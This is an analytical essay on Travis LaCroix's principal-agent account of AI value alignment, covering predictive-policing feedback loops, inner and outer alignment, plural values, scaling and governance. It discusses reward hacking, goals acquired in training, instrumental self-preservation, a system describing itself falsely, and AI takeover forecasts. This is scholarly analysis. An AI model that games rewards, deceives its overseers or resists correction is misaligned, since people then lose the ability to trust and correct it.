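In an example with invented numbers, two districts have equal crime. The department has 100 patrols and, for historical reasons, sends 60 to the first district and 40 to the second. Each patrol makes five arrests a month, so the first district records 300 arrests and the second 200. Software that allocates patrols in proportion to arrests then gives the first district 300/500 of them, which is 60 again. This repeats every month, so the records always seem to confirm the split, and the software looks accurate because arrests do occur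 where it predicts them.

The error can also grow. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) models patrols with an urn, much like those in LaCroix's signalling games. Each ball drawn determines which district the police visit, and if they find a crime there, they add another ball for that district. Suppose a visit finds a crime 10 per cent of the time in one district and 11 per cent in the other. Patrols in proportion to crime would give the second district about 52 per cent of visits. In the model, its share approaches 100 per cent in the long run, with probability 1.

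A better proxy, such as a survey asking residents about crimes they have suffered, would not depend on where the police already go. The case is hard to place on LaCroix's axes. His 2026 paper puts biased arrest records on the objectives axis in one passage and bias in collecting the data on the information axis in another. He can defend this, since he says that the axes interact. But in the invented example, neither the department nor the software has the true crime rates, so unequal information between them does not explain why the split persists.

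### What the principal cannot see

LaCroix holds that even a perfect objective function does not guarantee alignment if people cannot tell what the system is doing. In the 2026 paper, LaCroix matches each of the economists' asymmetries to a difficulty in machine learning.

| Asymmetry | What the principal lacks | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse selection | Knowledge of the agent's traits before delegating | Networks with too many parameters for anyone to interpret, often built from data of uncertain origin |
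| Moral hazard | Sight of what the agent does | Learning that nobody can fully observe, as when a system tries unsafe actions in order to explore |
| Non-verifiability | A way to establish whether the agent did what it should | The difficulty of overseeing systems as they become more complex and widespread |

Nyrup doubts that the analogy is very deep. A human agent usually knows more about their own behaviour and abilities than the principal does. An AI system may not have such information, or may be unable to use it as a person would. Relying on the analogy therefore risks treating the system as more like a person than it is.

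LaCroix's definition can survive this objection, because he counts an asymmetry whenever the principal knows too little to assess, verify or predict the agent's behaviour, whether or not the agent knows more. But he loses the use of many of the economists' tools. An insurer can offer a cheap policy with a high excess and a more expensive one with a low excess. Careful drivers will tend to choose the first because they know they are careful, and their choice gives the insurer information it couldn't observe directly. An image classifier that fails on scans from one make of machine doesn't know that it fails, so the hospital has to test it. When someone does know more than the hospital, it is often the company that sold the system. A vendor who hides poor test results from a hospital is a clear case of adverse selection, but the better-informed party is the vendor rather than the classifier.

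Nyrup says only that an AI system does not necessarily know about itself. If some systems have usable information about their own behaviour, the economists' methods may become relevant to them.

### Goals that nobody wrote down

LaCroix sees a big difference between people, who bring their own values to a job, and artificial agents, which have no inherent values, only an objective function that people gave them. Researchers use "outer alignment" for the match between that function and what people intended, and "inner alignment" for the match between a well-specified function and how the trained system behaves. LaCroix puts outer alignment on the objectives axis and inner alignment on the information axis.

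Suppose engineers reward a warehouse robot only for fetching red boxes, which is exactly what they want. During training, the red boxes are always by the door. The robot may learn to fetch whatever is by the door, and it will earn full reward until someone moves the boxes. The objective function is correct, but the engineers don't know what the robot has learned, so LaCroix would call this a problem of information. However, the training caused the habit by rewarding two different goals equally. An engineer who could read the network perfectly would find the fault sooner but would still have to retrain the robot.

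LaCroix could reply that inner alignment belongs on the information axis because a fully informed engineer would never have released the robot. But a fully informed engineer would also have noticed a badly chosen objective function, so the same reasoning would put every alignment problem on the information axis and none on the objectives axis.

A trained network may pursue goals that nobody wrote down, even though an untrained one has no values of its own. The 2022 draft itself says that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal, so nobody needs to program it in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also observe that a conflict of interest can develop after training begins, even though the designer set the goal. Goals acquired in training seem to be a separate source of misalignment, with no obvious place in LaCroix's scheme.

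### Does alignment require language?

The 2022 draft uses the principal-agent account to argue that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment. The argument has seven steps:

1. Principal-agent problems are mainly problems of unequal information.
2. Alignment problems have the same structure as principal-agent problems.
3. So alignment problems are mainly problems of unequal information.
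4. Solving such a problem takes some capacity to transfer information, and more complex problems take a richer capacity.
5. So complex alignment problems need a rich capacity to transfer information.
6. Language is a uniquely robust capacity of this kind.
7. So sufficiently complex alignment requires language.

The version in *Philosophical Studies* keeps the conclusion but reduces the argument to three claims: alignment is a principal-agent problem, such problems are fundamentally about transferring information, and language transfers it with unique flexibility. In both versions, LaCroix also points to human beings, who use language to pass on norms to their children and to cooperate in complex ways. His second argument comes from the history of AI. Early systems were brittle because programmers had to write every rule by hand. Modern systems learn their own rules, but people still write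 their objective functions by hand, and LaCroix thinks that language would make those flexible too. These arguments make a good case that language is useful, which is LaCroix's fallback position if his claim that it is necessary fails.

LaCroix defines robust alignment as alignment close enough to perfect for the stakes involved, but in the seven steps of his argument he uses "robust" to mean "complex". A train's emergency brake must do what people want almost without fail, but what they want is simple and can be conveyed without language. The argument therefore covers, at most, complex tasks.

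Step 3 conflicts with the structural definition, under which a bad objective function is enough to cause a problem. The homeowner can overcome her gardener's reluctance with a contract that pays him to weed. For a machine, the reward function is the contract, so if it is wrong, no other contract can correct it. In the 2026 paper, LaCroix accepts that misaligned incentives can generate the problem in AI, although they are neither necessary nor sufficient for it in economics. So the two kinds of problem may have the same structure but different causes, and step 3 requires the causes to be the same.

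The draft tries to close this gap by saying that unequal information stops people from writing complete contracts. This is sometimes true. For example, the designers of the boat-racing program presumably wanted it to finish the race, and they could have told that to a system that understood them. But in the policing example nobody knew the true crime rates, so no conversation between the department and the software would have revealed them. As the draft also says, "Information alone cannot cause action," so a system that understands what people want must also be disposed to act on it.

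The fault in the move from step 6 to step 7 is simpler. The best tool for a job need not be the only one. LaCroix considers one alternative to language, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from what they do. He objects that many goals fit the same behaviour. A commuter who always takes the coast road may like the view or dislike the toll on the other route. People also make poor choices, and watching them takes longer than asking. These are real weaknesses, but they show only that demonstrations convey goals less well than language, which is also an imperfect guide to what people want.

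Even a very simple channel can carry a lot of information if people use it repeatedly. For example, a person can teach a system by picking the better of two options. Each choice gives at most one bit, but 20 well-chosen questions can single out one possibility among 2^20, or just over a million. The method works without language, but it fails if the system doesn't consider the right possibility.

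Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, gives people information about a system without the system using language. The draft considers only the reverse case, a future device that reads people's values directly from their thoughts. LaCroix replies that people may think in a mental language, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed, in which case the device would still be using language. Fodor's hypothesis is about human thought and does not show that measuring activity in an artificial network is linguistic communication. In another footnote, LaCroix says that any solution general and systematic enough for complex alignment will be "inherently linguistic". That would protect the main claim by making it true by definition, but the claim would then give engineers no reason to prefer conversation to any other method.

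The circle game that LaCroix studied with Noukhovitch and colleagues suggests that language also helps least when goals conflict. A system that had acquired a goal of its own could describe itself fluently but falsely.

### Language before loss of control

In the draft, LaCroix also raises a worry about timing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2014 that anyone who built a machine with full command of language would also have built human-level AI, or be very close to it. If Bostrom is right and alignment requires language, people might be unable to align AI until they had already built a system they could not control. LaCroix acknowledges that Bostrom may be wrong.

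LaCroix denies in both versions that fluent language models have language in the relevant sense, so he does not think they remove this worry. He calls them "impressive syntax engines" that learn the form of language but not its meaning, which he says human readers supply. The 2024 article describes their output as literally meaningless. It adds that training on human feedback has made the models commercially useful, but that this does not show they are aligned with human values.

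But the same article concedes that merely functional understanding might be enough to solve some alignment problems. Current models have at least that much. They carry out long tasks from written instructions and change course when a user corrects them, and people can still switch them off and retrain them. If this counts as linguistic communication, then AI acquired language while people could still control it, and the draft's worry was misplaced. If not, people are already conveying complicated wishes to machines without language, which undermines the claim that language is necessary.

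Saying that it counts is more natural. In that case, current systems already meet the language condition, and the remaining misalignment has other causes, including badly chosen objectives and goals acquired in training. Bostrom could still be right that the remaining step to human-level AI is short, which would leave people little time to use language to align these systems before control became much harder.

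## Plural values, scale and governance, 2025 to 2026

Most AI systems affect many people who want different things. LaCroix's third source of misalignment, the principals axis, covers the conflicts between them. Value alignment is usually described in terms of human values in general, which avoids these conflicts. LaCroix argues that "human values" refers to either nothing or something too vague to use, because no specific preference is shared by everyone, and the ideals that everyone accepts, such as justice or welfare, are too abstract to guide engineers.

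The list of rules that everyone accepts could shrink quickly as a group grows. Suppose there are 1,000 possible rules for a chatbot, and each person accepts 90 per cent of them, independently of everyone else. On average, two people will share 810 rules and ten will share about 350, while a hundred will probably share none. But real preferences are not independent. Nearly all patients, doctors and insurers want a hospital's software not to recommend fatal doses, and that rule is specific enough to test. People can value conflicting things and still share some values, though the shared values leave many questions open. Unanimity is also a very strict requirement, and elections work without it.

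The way companies train their models supports the axis better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. LaCroix objects that this mostly fits models to average preferences. If 60 per cent of people want blunt medical advice and 40 per cent want it gentle, a model that gives everyone blunt advice serves the 40 per cent badly. Some newer methods preserve disagreement. Jury learning, for example, models several evaluators and keeps their judgments separate, and the Habermas Machine approximates a structured democratic debate. LaCroix accepts that such methods can work in principle, but thinks the commercial demand for one consistent product favours averaging.

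LaCroix divides principals into two overlapping groups. Shareholders make, deploy, regulate, use or profit from a system, and need not own shares. Stakeholders are the people the system affects, including the general public. He expects the most serious misalignment where the two groups are distinct, as when an algorithm raises a company's profits at the public's expense. Grouping ordinary users with developers is a little odd, since someone chatting with a model on their phone can't inspect it any more than a bystander can.

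LaCroix concludes that a system is aligned only for someone and only to a degree. A fraud detector, for example, is badly misaligned with the fraudsters it catches, who are stakeholders by LaCroix's definition, but nobody thinks the bank should fix that. To say which conflicts matter, we also need a view about whose claims are legitimate, which the principals axis does not provide.

### People who never delegated anything

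In his review of the book, Nyrup accepts that some conflicts between principals fit a definition built on delegation. His example is privacy on online platforms, where users and owners both delegate tasks to the same system, which serves their objectives very unequally. But he is not convinced by LaCroix's decision to put environmental damage and copyright infringement on this axis too. He imagines a child who never used any of the technology and who dies in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips. Her death is a grave injustice, but she delegated nothing to anyone, and Nyrup suggests that her complete exclusion from the delegation is a core part of the injustice.

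LaCroix's 2026 paper allows someone whom a system merely affects to be a principal. The child can then count as a principal, but only if we give up the idea that a principal is someone who hands over a task. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality, and they have other remedies for it, such as taxes and safety laws. Even if a chip company specified its AI system's objective perfectly and knew everything about how the system works, the mine would be just as dangerous. Nyrup seems to be right about this case.

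Nyrup also suggests reserving the name "value alignment problem" for the objectives axis and treating it as one of a broader class of delegation problems. He admits that this may be a quibble, but thinks it matters because LaCroix dislikes imprecise language. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) complain that "alignment" suggests moral harmony between people and machines when the technical work uses narrow stand-ins such as reward models. Applying the word to mining deaths as well makes it even less precise. With Nyrup's usage, one can say that a system is aligned with its owner's objectives but unjust to everyone else. But the owner could then truthfully advertise the system as aligned, which could mislead buyers who hadn't learned to ask whose objectives it was aligned with.

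### Does alignment get harder with scale?

In an interview for Durham University's *New book delves into the ethical dilemmas of using AI* (2025), LaCroix said the "guiding faith" of many people in AI is that more computing power and bigger models lead to better performance. He proposed that the risk of misalignment also grows with scale. The 2026 paper develops this into a "scaling hypothesis for value-aligned AI", according to which alignment gets harder as models become more general, companies deploy them more widely, and the people they affect become more diverse. A more general model has to behave well in more situations, many of them unlike those it was trained on. Wider deployment brings in unfamiliar laws and customs, and a more diverse public has more conflicting values. The largest models are also the hardest to examine, and only a few institutions have the expertise and computing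 power to do it.

LaCroix's contrasting case is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. He attributes part of its success to its narrow target, which limits the number of people with a direct stake, and to an objective that is easy to formalise. General-purpose models are used in education, healthcare, journalism and government, and LaCroix says their failures are often conflicts between legitimate values.

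The comparison does not isolate the effect of scale. Biologists can check a predicted protein structure by experiment, but no experiment can establish how blunt medical advice should be. Predictive policing is also narrow, and a single city may be its only user, yet it is LaCroix's main example of misalignment. Pocket calculators serve people of every culture without any conflict of values. These cases suggest that the difficulty of alignment depends mainly on whether people can state and check the objective. Generality makes alignment harder largely because it adds tasks for which they can't.

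LaCroix calls the hypothesis a structural claim, not a theorem, but he also says that it predicts a gradient of difficulty. It should then be possible to describe evidence that would count against it. This is in tension with his view that nobody can measure misalignment when objectives are complex. If so, nobody can show that a general model is further from its objective than a narrow one.

It is also unclear what "harder" means, because a system can have a lower error rate and still make more mistakes. Suppose a narrow tool makes one serious mistake in every 100 tasks and handles 10,000 tasks, so it makes 100 mistakes. A general model that makes one in every 1,000 but handles ten million tasks makes 10,000, a hundred times as many.

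More modest measurements could still test the hypothesis. Researchers could check whether more general models break a fixed set of narrow rules, such as never disclosing a diagnosis to an employer, more often or take more work to reach the same error rate. They could also survey different groups as a system spreads to see whether their opinions of it diverge. If general models followed the rules better and opinions converged, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. This outcome is plausible because a general model can follow different instructions for different users, giving blunt advice to people who want it and gentle advice to others. That doesn't help when a system makes one decision that affects many people, such as which of 50 applicants gets a job.

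### Institutions for each axis

LaCroix's main conclusion is that alignment is a problem of governance "rather than engineering alone". He thinks people cannot eliminate misalignment and so need institutions that keep finding and correcting it. He names different institutions for each axis.

| Axis | What the institutions decide or change | LaCroix's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Which goals a system may pursue, and within what limits | Internal safety review boards, regulators, standards bodies, liability rules |
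| Information | Who can find out how a system works and what it does | Transparency requirements, audits, interpretability standards, incident reporting, independent evaluators |
| Principals | Whose interests prevail when they conflict | Public consultation, stakeholder representation, collective feedback, democratic oversight, participatory design |

He also warns that progress on one axis can cause trouble on another. Consulting more groups, for example, can make it harder to specify an objective.

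In *Research*, a statement on his website, LaCroix writes that solutions to alignment problems will not come from changing training data or algorithms. The 2026 paper makes a weaker claim that is easier to defend, presenting the framework as a complement to technical work. A regulator can require an audit, but the auditor needs a method that finds faults, and even an excellent method does little for the public if the company can keep the results secret. The institutions also create new principal-agent problems. Citizens delegate to a regulator, who may rely on auditors whom the company pays, and at each step the agent may know more than the principal.

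Gabriel argued in his 2020 paper that the main task in value alignment is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, not to discover which moral principles are true. He and Geoff Keeling developed a later version of this view in 2025. As LaCroix describes it, a system can count as aligned if people set its objectives by a procedure they regard as legitimate, even if they still disagree about values.

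LaCroix replies that agreement on a procedure would not solve the problems on the other two axes. Even after a perfectly fair vote, engineers would still need a proxy for what the voters chose, and the voters might be unable to tell whether the system was following it. He also doubts that real procedures can be completely fair, since some people always have more power, expertise and information than others.

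This is a good answer to anyone who expects a fair vote to guarantee good behaviour, but a weaker one to those who propose fairness as the standard for deciding whose values count. Fair trials are still worth having even though they can convict an innocent person when the evidence is bad. LaCroix himself needs some such standard to explain why a bank may ignore the fraudsters' complaints but not those of honest customers whose accounts it has frozen.

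### When voluntary guidelines hold

Before he turned to AI governance in general, LaCroix studied one of its weakest forms, voluntary ethical principles. By 2019, researchers had counted at least 84 documents setting out ethical principles for AI. Most are voluntary, and following them takes time and money. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) used evolutionary game theory to study when people would follow them anyway.

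Their model has a population of 100 researchers who work in groups of up to 20, such as laboratories. Each researcher starts with an endowment of 1 and either cooperates, by following the guidelines, or defects. Five parameters describe the situation:

- *N* is the size of the groups.
- *c* is the fraction of the endowment that cooperation costs.
- *p\** is the fraction of a group that must cooperate for the group to succeed.
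- *r* is the perceived probability that something bad happens if the group fails.
- *m* is the fraction of the endowment that each member would then lose.

In a successful group, defectors keep 1 and cooperators keep 1 − *c*. In a group that fails, defectors expect 1 − *rm* and cooperators expect 1 − *rm* − *c*. Defectors therefore always do better than cooperators in the same group. A person does better by cooperating only when their choice is likely enough to tip the group from failure to success.

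Behaviour spreads by imitation. The model picks two researchers at random, and the first may copy the second. The probability of copying is 50 per cent if their payoffs are equal and rises with the second researcher's payoff advantage. At the settings LaCroix and Mohseni used, an advantage of 0.1 raises it to about 62 per cent. Researchers also sometimes change their behaviour at random.

There are four possible outcomes. Under some conditions nearly everyone defects, and under a few rare ones nearly everyone cooperates. Under the remaining conditions, both universal defection and a mixture of cooperators and defectors are stable, and the population spends most of its time near one or the other, depending on the parameters. Cooperation is most common when cooperators give up little, groups are small, success requires only a small (but non-zero) fraction of cooperators, and the expected loss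 *rm* is high. Because only the product of *r* and *m* matters, an unlikely large loss can have the same effect as a likely small one.

The payoffs show why group size matters. Suppose half of a group must cooperate and *rm* is 0.5. In a group of four, a researcher's choice decides the outcome at most 44 per cent of the time, so cooperating gains them at most 0.22 on average. In a group of 20, these maximums fall to 18 per cent and 0.09. If cooperation costs 0.1, it can be worthwhile in the group of four but never in the group of 20.

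LaCroix and Mohseni recommend keeping costs low, starting with small voluntary groups, informing people about the risks, and asking for only a few things at a time. They applied this advice to UNESCO, which was then drafting a global recommendation on AI ethics for its 193 member states. They saw little reason to expect the recommendation to work better than the earlier documents, and suggested a short list of modest aims whose details each state could fill in.

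The advice to start small relies on the model's assumption that a group suffers only from its own failure. That assumption often fails for AI, because a careless competitor's system can harm everyone, including careful laboratories. When one defector is enough to cause the harm, *p\** is close to 1, and cooperation has poor prospects in the model when the threshold is that high. A handful of leading companies would be a small enough group, but each might lose a lot by holding back while the others went ahead. The model also assumes that everyone who promises to cooperate does so. LaCroix and Mohseni offer their results as tentative hypotheses to combine with empirical evidence.

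### Superintelligence

LaCroix covers superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human abilities) in an appendix to his book. In the Durham University interview, he said that alignment is urgent because a few very powerful actors develop and deploy AI, not because of "hypothetical threats from superintelligent AI". LaCroix and colleagues are more critical. They coin the word "glosslighting" for using a familiar term in a narrow technical sense, which lets a speaker benefit from its everyday meaning and deny that meaning when someone objects. For instance, "agent" suggests a being with intentions, but in technical use it can mean any program that maps inputs to outputs. They argue that such terms support speculative stories about superintelligence, both hopeful and catastrophic, and that these stories generate profitable hype.

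Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and invented RLHF, said in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he sees a one in three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year unless development slows. He also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping it under control.

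Hype does not explain this forecast well. Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he wants AI companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft, which someone trying to sell AI would be unlikely to propose. A speaker's motives also do not show whether a forecast is true, and superintelligence can be near even if it is still hypothetical. The forecast is one expert's judgement, though, and he puts the chance of the one-year scenario below 50%.

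Much of LaCroix's account does not depend on who is right. According to Patel, Christiano expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models. Reward hacks, such as the boat-racing program circling for points, are the kind of proxy problem LaCroix puts on his objectives axis. Audits and incident reports would also be useful on either view.

LaCroix's priorities depend on how likely an AI takeover is. Conflicts between shareholders and stakeholders matter a lot when a system serves one group at the expense of another. But nearly everyone would lose in a takeover, so almost all principals share the value "do not seize power from humanity", which is concrete enough to guide engineers. Principals could still disagree about how much risk to accept and who should decide. In the commons model, LaCroix and Christiano would disagree about the value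 of *r*, the risk, and a company that thinks the risk is close to zero has no reason to pay for caution. LaCroix and Mohseni suggested that overstating the consequences of failing to cooperate might do less harm than understating them, which is hard to reconcile with the 2026 complaint about catastrophic stories.

LaCroix wants institutions to manage misalignment over time, correcting systems as problems appear and as people's values change. That works for a biased hiring program, which an employer can switch off, but it would not work for a system that could prevent people from correcting it. People would have to get that system's goals right, or restrict what it could do, before it became that powerful. LaCroix writes in his research statement that keeping control of AI systems will become increasingly essential, but the institutions he proposes in 2026 can correct a system only while people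 still have that control.
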